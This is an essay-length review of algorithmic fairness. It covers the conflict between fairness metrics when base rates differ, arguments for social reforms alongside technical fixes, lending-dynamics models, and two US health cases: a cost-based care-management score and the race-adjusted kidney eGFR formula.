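*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) proves that equal error rates and equal meaning also conflict for predictions with more than two possible outcomes. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal meaning.

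When groups have different base rates, developers must give up some fairness, and the amount can be calculated. Suppose 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B are true cases, and a tool flags 60 percent of true cases and 10 percent of other people in both groups. Its error rates are equal, but it flags 35 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in error rates is 15 percentage points. No tool that separates true cases from other people this well can have a lower total. The minimum is the difference in base rates (30 points) multiplied by the tool's predictive signal, which is the share of true cases it flags minus the share of other people it flags (0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5). An upstream reform that narrows the difference in base rates to 10 points lowers the minimum to 5.

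Better engineering can still improve results. Matsui Smola and Smola tested three existing methods for removing group information from data, using COMPAS and two income datasets. Most results fell well short of the limit, so developers could have achieved more accuracy at the same level of unfairness.

### What developers can trade

With unequal base rates, developers have to decide which metric to give up. They could lower group A's false positive rate to 10 percent and keep flags 60 percent reliable, but the tool would then miss 85 percent of the group's true cases instead of 40 percent. Chouldechova did a similar calculation for COMPAS. To match the false positive rate for white defendants with equally reliable flags, the tool would have to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who were later rearrested. ProPublica found that it missed 28 percent.

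They could instead let flags be more reliable in one group than the other. A crude way is to add wrong flags in group B until its false positive rate is also 40 percent. Both groups then have the same error rates, but a flag is right 60 percent of the time in group A and only 27 percent in group B, and 240 more people in group B are wrongly flagged. A better way is to use a different threshold for each group. Chouldechova thinks unequal reliability may sometimes be the best available compromise, and found that even a small difference in reliability allows a wide range of error rates. In the United States, however, a higher threshold for Black defendants would often break the law against treating people differently by race.

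### Ben Green's case against the narrow frame

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the dilemma looks inescapable only because analysts hold everything outside the decision fixed. Green draws on two ideas of equality from law and philosophy. Formal equality means treating people alike when they have similar characteristics at the time of the decision. Substantive equality aims to end social hierarchies, in which dominant groups treat others as inferior and get more of what matters. A college that admits students on grades and test scores alone can satisfy formal equality, but if Black applicants had worse schools, it also carries that disadvantage forward. In Green's view, most work on algorithmic fairness relies on formal equality.

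Green describes two responses to the impossibility result that stay within this frame. One, the "fair contest" response, is that a single metric is the right one. Northpointe took this position in the COMPAS dispute, as did Flores and colleagues, and both chose equal meaning as the metric. Green accepts that Black defendants in the United States have a higher average risk of reoffending, and attributes this to past and present discrimination, not to policing alone. The fair contest response treats the effects of that discrimination as neutral facts about individuals. It also leaves out how detention affects the people detained.

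Green imagines a perfect risk tool, which in the example above would flag exactly the 500 people in group A and the 200 in group B who will be rearrested. Its error rates would be zero for both groups and its flags would always be right, so both sides in the COMPAS dispute would have to call it fair. If the court detained everyone the tool flagged, half of group A and a fifth of group B would go to jail.

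The imperfect tool also flagged 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, because the example has as many wrong flags as missed cases in each group. Perfect accuracy would greatly benefit the 200 people in group A and 80 in group B who would be spared a wrong flag, but the gap in detention rates would still be 30 points. No metric can show whether that gap is unjust, because that depends on a moral question. Someone who thinks predicted crime justifies detention, whatever caused the risk, can accept the gap. Green holds that detaining people at these unequal rates punishes Black communities for conditions that others unjustly imposed on them.

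The "formalism" response is to weigh the metrics against one another instead of choosing one in advance. Its defenders say that algorithms force officials to state trade-offs that judges leave unspoken. Green thinks this clarity requires ignoring most of the available options, since it limits the court's choice to release or detention and excludes changes to housing, schooling or the use of jail from the start. Equal error rates would not remove the injustice either, because it remains even with the perfect tool, which has equal error rates. Green adds that adopting a risk tool makes it seem legitimate to detain people for what they might do, which hinders campaigns for alternatives, though this political claim is harder to establish than the arithmetic.

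### Upstream and downstream reform before trial

Green looks for a solution in the work of three scholars who faced similar dilemmas about equality. The legal scholar Martha Minow observed that treating everyone the same can preserve old disadvantages, while special treatment can stigmatise the people it is meant to help. Minow and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson responded by asking why a difference between people had become a disadvantage. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin asked why so much depended on a few contests. Green turns these questions into two kinds of reform. Upstream reform reduces group differences before the decision, and downstream reform makes an unfavourable decision less harmful. In college admissions, upstream reform would mean fairer school funding, and downstream reform would mean more routes to a comfortable life without a degree.

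Green analyzes pretrial detention in three steps, starting with the source of the inequality. Racial hierarchy has given Black defendants a higher average risk, and detention adds to their disadvantage by raising their chance of conviction and lowering their later employment.

Upstream, Green cites studies in which wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduced crime, and also proposes decriminalising conduct that lawmakers made criminal to subjugate minorities. Downstream, courts could detain fewer people at every level of risk. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, and Green reports that they observed no increase in reoffending. Courts could also offer high-risk defendants social and material support, or governments could reduce the damage that detention does to a defendant's case and job prospects. Green answers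 the objection that detaining fewer people endangers the public by citing a study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, in which detention prevented some crime in the short term but increased it later, with no net effect.

Green then asks what algorithms could contribute. They could help people obtain welfare or housing, clear old criminal records automatically, or direct support to defendants who need it. A new measure of risk could count the harm that detention does to defendants and their communities. Statistical analysis can also support reform, as it did when researchers documented racial disparities in police stop-and-frisk searches. Green does not expect any of these to solve the problem alone.

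Evidence that social programmes reduce crime is not enough to show that they would narrow the gap between groups. Suppose a programme lowers both base rates in the example by 10 points, to 40 and 10 percent. With predictions of the same quality, the false positive rates fall to about 27 and 4 percent. Both groups benefit and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 22, but among people who will not be rearrested, those in group A are now six times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B, up from four times. An upstream reform has to help the disadvantaged group more than the other to bring the groups together.

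The benefit of a successful reform also depends on whether developers refit the model. The fall in group A's false positive rate from 40 to 17 percent assumes that they do. Otherwise, the tool could keep flagging the same 500 people because it relies on old criminal records. If rearrests fall by two-fifths among both flagged and unflagged people, only 180 of the 500 flagged people will be rearrested. The other 320 are among the 700 people who will not be, so the false positive rate rises to 46 percent. The county's reform would then reduce reoffending but make the tool less fair to group A. A joint plan would include a date for refitting the model.

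### A pay gap without a discriminatory rule

Social conditions can produce a disparity even when an algorithm does not predict anyone's conduct. *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) studied more than a million Uber drivers in the United States and found that women earned about 7 percent less than men per hour of active driving. The algorithm that sends trip requests does not use drivers' gender, and the study found no sign that passengers' cancellations explained the gap. Some of the researchers worked or had worked for Uber.

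Three differences explained why men earned more. First, men had more experience on the platform, because they drove more hours a week and were less likely to leave, and experienced drivers earn more. Men and women learned at the same rate per trip. Second, men drove faster, so they completed more trips. Third, women drove less often in areas that were lucrative but less safe, mostly because they lived elsewhere and tended to work near home.

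Cook and colleagues attribute the pay gap partly to drivers' "preferences and constraints". *A broader view of discrimination* accepts the figures but disputes this reading. Cook and colleagues did not examine why so many women leave. Men's participation is 2.7 times women's, a far larger gap than the one in pay, and harassment by passengers could be one reason. Women who drive as fast as men might receive lower ratings for seeming aggressive. Unsafe streets and the cost of housing restrict where women can work. These mechanisms, which the chapter proposes, are plausible, but the pay data do not show how much each one matters.

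People who disagree about whether to call this discrimination could still agree on remedies. Uber could make harassment easier to report, act on those reports, warn drivers who speed, and teach new drivers the strategies that others learn from experience. Cities could make neighbourhoods safer for women. The dispatch algorithm does not use gender, so a rule against using it would change nothing.

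### Real differences and faulty records

Green's argument is weaker where the groups differ mainly in how much of their reoffending is recorded. In the FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Suppose 40 percent of each of two groups reoffend, but police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30 and 20 percent. The impossibility result applies to predictions of arrest, but a label that measured reoffending accurately would give equal base rates and remove the conflict. A technical remedy might then be enough, but that label is hard to build because nobody has a full record of who committed the crimes that police never solved.

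Other differences between groups are real, and adjusting the data to remove them would make it less accurate. In an example from *A broader view of discrimination*, children from richer families have better schooling, which gives them skills that employers need. A model that predicts job performance accurately will rank them higher. Hiding relevant information from the model can make the outcome worse. Programmers build useful skills by contributing to open-source software, which they write and share publicly, but many open-source communities are hostile to women and minorities. A company that ignores this experience hires less capable programmers on average and disadvantages the women who learned the skills despite the hostility.

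Most gaps in base rates probably reflect both flawed records and unequal social conditions. An agency therefore needs to find out how much of a gap comes from its records before it chooses between changing the label the algorithm predicts and reforming those conditions.

### What is left of the impossibility

Neither kind of reform refutes the theorem, despite the reference to escape in Green's title. Upstream reform moves society towards equal base rates, one of the theorem's two exceptions, but that can take a very long time. Jesuit missions among the Guaraní of South America closed in 1767 and 1768, yet *A broader view of discrimination* cites research in which literacy is still 10 to 15 percent higher in places closer to a former mission. Until base rates converge, a county that uses a risk tool has to accept unfairness by at least one metric, and Green offers little help in choosing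 which.

Downstream reform doesn't change the base rates or error rates, but it reduces the harm they cause. Chouldechova shows that, among people who will not be rearrested, the average difference in punishment between two groups equals the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the extra punishment that a flag brings. If a flag means 60 days in jail and no flag means release, the 30-point gap between groups A and B produces an average difference of 18 days. The upstream reform, with a refitted model, reduces this to about 4 days. Cutting the detention to 10 days instead reduces it to 3 days, and doing both reduces it to less than one day.

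This is one of the interactions on which the case for joint design depends, and it means that *U*(*t*, *s*) in the earlier notation is no longer a sum. If a flag leads to 60 days of detention, a technical remedy that narrows the gap in false positive rates by 10 points saves 6 days per person. Once the county has cut the penalty to 10 days, the same remedy saves only one. A county that expects to shorten detention soon might reasonably spend less on improving the tool.

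Green concedes that much disagreement would remain, since people differ over which inequalities are unjust and how to weigh equality against other values. But changing the consequences of a flag can also change which errors matter. If a flag led to drug treatment or help with housing instead of jail, errors would most harm people who needed help but had a low score. COMPAS missed later rearrests more often among white defendants, so the same scores would put white defendants at a disadvantage. If the county kept a threshold it had chosen to limit wrongful detention, many people of both races would also go without support.

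## A lending model that compares changing the threshold with changing the penalty

A decision can also change the base rates that limit later decisions. A borrower who repays a loan builds credit and is more likely to qualify for the next one, while a missed payment does the opposite. Researchers mostly study this feedback with mathematical models, because measuring it directly would mean lending by rules they expect to harm people. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) calls such lending indefensible and incompatible with fair-lending regulations.

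### Two models of fair lending with opposite results

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models one round of lending. A borrower who repays gains 75 points of credit score and one who defaults loses 150, so a loan raises a person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The paper applies this model to about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, a bank that maximises profit lends only to people with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying, and the average score of Black applicants does not fall. If the bank must also lend to equal shares of Black and white applicants, it approves many more Black applicants who are likely to default, and the group's average score falls. If a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, the bank lends so cautiously that the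 same rule does not lower the group's average score. The effect of a fairness metric on the people it is meant to protect can therefore depend on the lender's profit margin.

*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (Williams and Kolter, 2019) reports a more hopeful result. It models lending over many rounds and assumes that refusals also do damage, by pulling a group's average chance of repayment towards a fixed level. A lender who maximises long-run profit from each group separately can drive the groups apart. In one example, groups that start with an average repayment chance of at least 76 percent rise to 98 percent, and groups that start lower settle at 62 percent. Under any of the fairness constraints studied, the groups converge, provided that interest rates are not too high and the lender estimates repayment equally well for both. But convergence can leave both groups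 worse off, as happened in a simulation on credit-score data when the lender used one threshold for everyone.

The two models differ in how long they run and in what happens to people who are refused a loan. Both treat the harm from a default as fixed and compare ways of setting the threshold.

### Repayment, thresholds and penalties

Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, let the policymaker change that harm too. Each applicant has a probability π of paying on time, and the lender approves everyone whose π is at or above a threshold β. After each round, π changes as follows:

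- after an on-time payment, it rises by *k*;
- after a late payment, it falls by *ck*;
- after a refusal, it stays the same.

It can't go below 0 or above 1. The penalty factor *c* is the damage from a late payment relative to the gain from an on-time one. Ignoring the bounds, an approved borrower's expected change is

π*k* − (1 − π)*ck* = *k*[π − *c*(1 − π)].

This is positive only if π is above *c*/(1 + *c*), the borrower's break-even point. Suppose *k* is 0.1. At *c* = 2, the break-even point is 0.67, so a borrower with a π of 0.6 loses 0.02 on average and one with 0.8 gains 0.04. At *c* = 1, the break-even point is 0.5, and the same borrowers gain 0.02 and 0.06.

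A lower penalty helps both borrowers, but the gap between them still grows from 0.2, to 0.26 at *c* = 2 and to 0.24 at *c* = 1. Whenever the lender approves both, the expected gap is multiplied by 1 + *k*(1 + *c*), which is more than one even with no penalty.

### What a threshold can and cannot do

Zhang and Hosoi compare an advantaged group A with a disadvantaged group D. They assume stochastic dominance, meaning that at any threshold, the share of A that qualifies is at least as large as the share of D that does. They also assume that the lender must use the same threshold for both groups, as US law on mortgage lending generally requires.

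By Proposition 3.2, if A dominates D above the threshold and has the higher average, A's average will improve by at least as much as D's, as long as nobody reaches 0 or 1 in that round. A corollary extends this to every threshold when A dominates D throughout, so under these conditions no threshold can narrow the gap between their averages.

The corollary is slightly too strong. It holds for thresholds at or above the break-even point but can fail below it, where some loans harm the borrower. The gap can then narrow because a larger share of A receives these loans, which doesn't help D. Suppose *k* is 0.1, *c* is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. Everyone in A has a π of 0.6, while half of D has 0.6 and half has 0.3. The lender approves all of A and half of D, and each loan lowers the borrower's π by 0.02 on average. A's average falls from 0.6 to 0.58 and D's from 0.45 to 0.44, so the gap narrows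 from 0.15 to 0.14.

According to Proposition 3.4, a single threshold gives both groups their highest possible averages in the next round, and A's average is still at least as high as D's. Away from the bounds, that threshold is the break-even point. Since no other threshold can raise D's average, a lender can narrow any remaining gap only by lowering A's.

By Proposition 3.5, everyone eventually ends up either certain to pay on time or below the threshold for good, whatever the threshold is. With *c* = 2 and a threshold of 0.67, a borrower who starts at a π of 0.8 has about a 76 percent chance of eventually reaching 1 and a 24 percent chance of permanent refusal. If the first payment is late, the borrower falls to 0.6 and never gets another loan. Each group splits in this way, so the model also produces inequality among people of the same race.

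### How the threshold and the penalty interact

The same numbers show why a lender and a regulator might need to act together. The table shows what happens to a borrower who starts at 0.6, with *k* still at 0.1.

| Threshold | Penalty factor *c* | Expected change in the first round | Chance of eventually reaching π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.02 | 39% |
| 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
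| 0.5 | 1 | +0.02 | 66% |

This borrower has an expected gain in the first round only if the regulator softens the penalty and the lender relaxes the threshold. If only the penalty changes, the borrower gains nothing because the lender still refuses the loan. The borrower can expect to lose in the first round if the lender relaxes the threshold but the penalty stays the same.

The lower threshold does better over the long run, because a borrower whose π reaches 1 stays there. Even at *c* = 2, lending to this borrower raises their expected final π from 0.6 to about 0.62. Softening the penalty as well raises it to about 0.80, although the softer penalty alone adds nothing. The case for joint design requires this kind of interaction, but its size here depends on invented numbers.

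### Three policies

Zhang and Hosoi compare three policies: changing only the threshold, lowering *c* for everyone, and lowering *c* only for group D. Under the last two, the policymaker can also reset the threshold, so both are joint designs, though the paper calls them structural interventions. In Green's terms, lowering *c* is a downstream reform.

The comparison depends on how much reform is possible. If the policymaker can cut *c* by half for group D alone, the model assumes that spreading the same effort over both groups would cut it by only a quarter for each. The policymaker then scores each policy by the gap between the groups' averages, which counts against it, and by the change in those averages compared with the best threshold before reform. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets how much the gap matters relative to the averages.

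The simulations drew samples of 1,000 from various starting distributions and ran for 20 rounds, with α at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. When both groups started with low chances of repayment, targeted help generally did best if the penalty was already low or the policymaker could cut it a lot, since smaller reforms left most people failing. When both groups started with high and similar chances, a large reform worked best if it covered everyone. When their chances were high but far apart, targeted help did best if the policymaker could cut group D's penalty substantially.

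Across the starting distributions, a policymaker who cared more about efficiency than equality was more likely to favour targeted help. A small example shows how this counterintuitive result can happen. Suppose groups A and D are the same size, and everyone in A has a π of 0.8 while everyone in D has a π of 0.6. Suppose also that *k* is 0.1, *c* starts at 2, and the lender always uses the break-even threshold.

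| After one round | Group A | Group D | Overall average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| *c* = 1.5 for everyone | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.725 | 0.25 |
| *c* = 1 for group D only | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

A softer penalty helps people only when they pay late, which people in D do twice as often. When help goes to everyone, half of it goes to people who seldom need it, and in this example it also widens the gap.

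### Levelling down

The policymakers who cared most about equality were the most likely to change only the threshold. A threshold can equalise the groups by making A worse off, and this scores better when α is high enough, even though D gains nothing. Derek Parfit used this problem, which philosophers call levelling down, as an objection to egalitarianism, arguing that if equality is good in itself, a change that harms some people and helps nobody must be in one way an improvement, which many find hard to believe.

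Zhang and Hosoi share the objection and find prioritarianism more attractive. On this view, a benefit matters more when the person receiving it is worse off, so a loss to A with no gain to D makes the outcome worse. The result is therefore more a reason to be wary of measuring success by the size of a gap than a reason to change thresholds.

The paper's formula may overrate levelling down. The paper prints the efficiency term with absolute values, so any loss counts as a gain. Suppose group A averages 0.9 before reform, the other group averages 0.8, and α is 0.5. Levelling A down to 0.8 scores 0.05 on the printed formula, while a reform that raises the groups to 0.95 and 0.85 scores 0. Without the absolute values, levelling down scores −0.05 and the reform still scores 0, so the ranking reverses. The absolute values are probably a misprint, since the text describes the term as a change in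 aggregate utility. But the paper does not make clear which version the simulations used, so its maps of recommended policies are less reliable than its propositions.

### Mortgage applicants in Massachusetts

Zhang and Hosoi also tried the model on mortgage data. Public records of mortgage applications in 2021 include the applicant's race but not later payments, while Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, publishes payment histories without race. The researchers used 8,867 Fannie Mae loans from Massachusetts to build a formula that predicts late payment from four features found in both datasets: the loan amount, its size relative to the home's value, the borrower's debt relative to income, and the number of units in the property. They then used the formula on people who had applied for loans to buy homes in the state.

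White applicants' predicted chances of paying on time were higher than Black applicants' across the whole range. At *c* = 2, the best averages the simulation could reach were about 0.94 for white applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants. If *c* was below 1, both groups approached certain repayment whatever the policy. If it was above 1 and the policymaker could reduce it a lot, lowering it for everyone worked best. If the reform is small and the policymaker prefers equality, the paper recommends a policy that it labels threshold-only but describes as lowering *c* for one group, so the recommendation is unclear.

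The predictions are weak: in a linear version of the formula, the four features explain about 2 percent of the variation in late payment. Adding credit score, which the public application records lack, raises this to about 7 percent. Zhang and Hosoi call the exercise illustrative and list other problems. A single late mortgage payment usually has fairly mild consequences, but the data contained too few defaults to model those instead. The simulation reassesses every household in every round, whereas real homeowners do not keep reapplying for their mortgages. The data also leave out people who never applied because they could not afford to, so they probably understate the racial gap in risk.

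The reforms that *c* stands for exist. Credit agencies could reduce the score drop after one missed payment, and lenders could offer forbearance, which lets borrowers pause or reduce payments, on good terms during a crisis. Zhang and Hosoi cite research showing that the borrowers who used forbearance early in the COVID-19 pandemic were largely minority and low-income, and that it reduced inequalities. They think the model may fit renting better than owning, since one missed rent payment is much more likely to lead to an eviction filing.

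### What the model leaves out

Assuming that refusal changes nothing may make lending look riskier than it is. If each refusal lowered a person's π by 0.03, perhaps because they had to borrow elsewhere on worse terms, a loan with an expected loss of 0.02 would be the better option. The lender should then approve some people below the break-even point, and changing the threshold alone could do more good. This is probably one reason Williams and Kolter, who count the harm of refusal, are more optimistic about fairness constraints.

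The policymaker's score also omits the cost of forbearance and the lender's profits, so a large cut in *c* looks better than it would if someone had to pay for it. Cost affects which remedy to choose as well as how much of it to use. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) includes explicit costs when it compares two ways to improve a selection process, reducing bias against a group and selecting a larger share of all applicants. In its example, where about 23 percent of applicants are women, selecting more people has a greater impact when disparity is high, and reducing bias works better when the gap is narrower.

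A softer penalty might also make people less careful about paying on time. At *c* = 1, a borrower with a π of 0.6 expects to gain 0.02, but if the reform lowered their π to 0.5, the expected gain would disappear. The pool of applicants may change too. In *Simulating Eutopia*, a group's application rate depends on the decisions its members have seen, so a lender who refuses many people from one group may receive fewer applications from it later.

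Lowering the penalty for one racial group could face the same legal objection as setting a separate threshold for that group. A forbearance programme for people with low incomes would be easier to defend, but it would include some members of A and leave out some members of D.

### Other models that change social conditions

*Locality of Technical Objects and the Role of Structural Interventions* (Cruz Cortés, Rajtmajer and Ghosh, 2022) had already compared fairness constraints with changes to the conditions that produce unequal scores. As Zhang and Hosoi describe it, one intervention changed the groups' initial scores and another gave the disadvantaged group a boost. In this lending model too, structural interventions could move the groups towards equality when constraints on the algorithm could not. Cruz Cortés and colleagues proposed changing the algorithm and the conditions together. Zhang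 and Hosoi add reforms of different sizes and a policymaker who must trade equality against efficiency.

However, *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) shows that long-term gaps can appear even between groups that start out equal and face fair, merit-based selection. When places are scarce, a group that gains a small lead by chance gets more places, and parents pass that advantage on to their children. An upstream reform might therefore need repeating even if it worked perfectly the first time.

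Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, design the decision rule and its consequences together and let people respond to both. They call the difference between what a person gets from a favourable and an unfavourable decision the "stakes". A person complies with a requirement, such as paying tax, if

cost of complying ≤ stakes × (chance of a favourable decision after complying − chance without complying).

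Suppose those chances are 80 and 30 percent in both groups, and the stakes are 2. Complying is then worth 1. In one of the paper's examples, costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 in one group and 1 in the other. About 84 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second will comply. Raising the stakes to 4 for the second group brings its compliance to 84 percent as well. The base rates are now equal, so the impossibility result no longer applies.

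The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. Penn and Patty prove that this is unavoidable when one group faces higher costs throughout. Governments already do something similar with means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income. The approach works only for behaviour that people can still change, so it could not equalise past criminal records. It also conflicts with softening penalties, because the disadvantaged group needs higher stakes to have the same incentive. An agency could avoid some of this conflict by offering larger rewards instead of harsher punishments.

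In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examine when a fairer approval threshold also benefits the lender, once loans have changed the applicants. They compare a policy that helps the worst-off group with one that aims to equalise the groups. The first never lowers any group's approval rate. It can also benefit the lender if approving disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than refusing them. The second may approve fewer advantaged applicants, so the lender's gain from one group must also outweigh its loss from the other. Choosing to help the worst-off group therefore avoids one form of levelling down without any social reform.

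Valdrighi and colleagues found that a lender who measures success by the accuracy of its decisions can seem to do better because applicants' prospects have worsened. They also found, on US credit-score data, that policies that gave fairness too little weight could miss gains for both the lender and applicants. The weight needed to avoid this rose as the score gain from repayment grew relative to the score loss from default. A regulator who reduced the score loss from default would therefore give the lender a reason to reconsider its thresholds.

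## Why social remedies depend on technical choices: two health cases

In Zhang and Hosoi's lending model, a softer penalty reaches exactly the borrowers the policymaker wants to help. But real services rarely have room for everyone, so someone has to choose who gets a place, often using a score. The third premise of the argument for joint design is that a poor label, formula or cut-off can misdirect even a generous service. Two cases from American medicine show in unusual detail how this happens.

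### A programme for the sickest patients

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complex illnesses. Dedicated nurses coordinate each patient's treatment, and patients get extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the people likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

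Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used tool at a large academic hospital. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. The tool calculated a risk score from a patient's insurance claims for the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th.

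The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. This choice was defensible because sick people usually cost more, insurers record spending carefully, and one purpose of the programme was to save money. When the Society of Actuaries reviewed the ten most widely used tools, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

### How cost hid illness

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the tool by comparing Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Clinical measurements also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

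A bias audit that checked the score only against its own label, cost, would have missed this. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The score therefore corresponded to roughly the same cost for both groups, so the tool passed the test that Flores and colleagues applied to COMPAS. It failed the same test when the outcome was illness instead of cost.

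The two results differ because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To use invented numbers, suppose each condition leads to $5,000 of spending on a white patient and $4,000 on a Black patient. A programme that admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $20,000 will admit white patients with four conditions, but Black patients only once they have five. Predicting cost more accurately would not help, because the cost predictions are already accurate.

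Earlier research suggests that poverty and race both help explain the lower spending. Poor patients may struggle to use their insurance because they live far from a clinic, lack transport or can't leave a job or a child. Race can also affect care directly, through patients' distrust of doctors or doctors' beliefs about their patients. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The hospital's records fit both explanations. Black patients had more illnesses than white patients but fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year compared with 4.9) and almost twice as many emergency visits.

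### What a different label changed

The study's best-known figure is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This figure comes from a simulation, not a new model. The researchers replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They chose whom to swap using each person's race and actual illnesses, information that a tool predicting next year's health without using race does not have.

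In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in the label they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. None of the models used race as an input. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
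|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected with the new label also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending.

Doctors did little to correct the original score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3 percent, and the difference between the two figures is small enough to be chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 percent.

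The researchers then approached the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. It found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Care management mainly prevents medical crises, and it increases the use of primary care and help at home, so it does not lower every kind of spending. Even a hospital manager who cares only about savings therefore has reason to predict avoidable cost rather than total cost. Predicting avoidable cost would raise the Black share of the top group to 21 percent. The hospital has to decide what the programme is for in order to choose between predicting avoidable cost and predicting chronic conditions.

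The effect of the label also depends on the size of the programme. Suppose a hospital adds 1,000 places and fills them in the proportions shown in the table. With the same nurses and budget, 141 Black patients gain a place under the total-cost label and 267 under the chronic-conditions label. A hospital that adds no places gets none of that additional benefit from changing the label. In the earlier notation, the value of the social choice *s* depends on the technical choice *t*, and vice versa.

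Similar problems can arise wherever an organisation predicts a convenient stand-in for what it wants to measure. Obermeyer and colleagues mention hiring tools that learn from supervisors' ratings, which may be prejudiced, and hospital rankings that penalise hospitals for treating poor patients because they are based on deaths and readmissions.

### What the new label could not repair

A patient who moves above the cut-off gets a nurse and more appointments, but the new label does not change the distance to care, the working hours or the distrust that kept spending on equally sick Black patients low. It also does not help people without insurance, who have no claims for the tool to score. It can repeat part of the old error too, because a chronic condition counts only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so someone who seldom sees a doctor may still look healthier than they are.

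Better access to care would in turn reduce the harm done by the original label, because equally sick patients would have similar costs if they received equal treatment. Until treatment is equal, a health system that opens clinics in poor neighbourhoods but keeps the original label could continue to give places to healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients.

### How a kidney formula delayed transplants

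In the second case, the unfairness was in the model. Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys clear waste from the blood. Measuring it directly is difficult, so laboratories calculate an estimate, called eGFR, from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A normal value for an adult under 60 is above 90, and people whose value falls below 15 eventually need dialysis or a transplant.

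The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network sets the rules for US transplant waiting lists. In *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*, a briefing to the network's board, Poff (2022) explains that an adult on the kidney list starts to build up waiting time once their GFR is 20 or less, or from the day they began dialysis. People with more waiting time generally get a kidney sooner.

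From 1999, the standard formulas also included race. One formula multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.21, and a later one multiplied it by about 1.16. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) trace this adjustment to the idea that Black people have more muscle on average, which they call a misconception without evidence.

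Suppose a Black patient and a non-Black patient of the same age and sex have the same creatinine level, and the formula without the race multiplier gives both an eGFR of 20. The multiplier of 1.16 raises the Black patient's result to 23.2, which is too high to qualify. The Black patient qualifies only when the unadjusted value falls to about 17.2. If it falls by two points a year, the Black patient starts to build up waiting time about 17 months later than the other patient, and the delay is longer if the disease progresses more slowly.

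In 2021, a task force from two kidney organisations recommended dropping race from the formula. Specialists had debated the change bitterly. Some saw it as an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought the crude division into Black and non-Black was itself unscientific. From 27 July 2022, the transplant network banned formulas that include race.

The ban applied only from that date. A Black patient who registered in August 2022 could qualify at the same kidney function as anyone else, but one with identical test results who had registered two years earlier kept the late starting date that the old formula had produced. That error would continue to affect the earlier patient's place in the queue until someone corrected it.

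### Giving back lost time

The network therefore adopted a second rule, which took effect on 5 January 2023. Every kidney transplant programme had to review its list, find Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed, and apply to have their waiting time backdated. A candidate qualified if an old test gave a result above 20 with the race multiplier and 20 or below without it. An eGFR that fell from 22 to 19 when the multiplier was removed would count, but one that fell from 14 to 11 would not, because both results are below the threshold. Waiting time could be backdated to before the patient joined the list.

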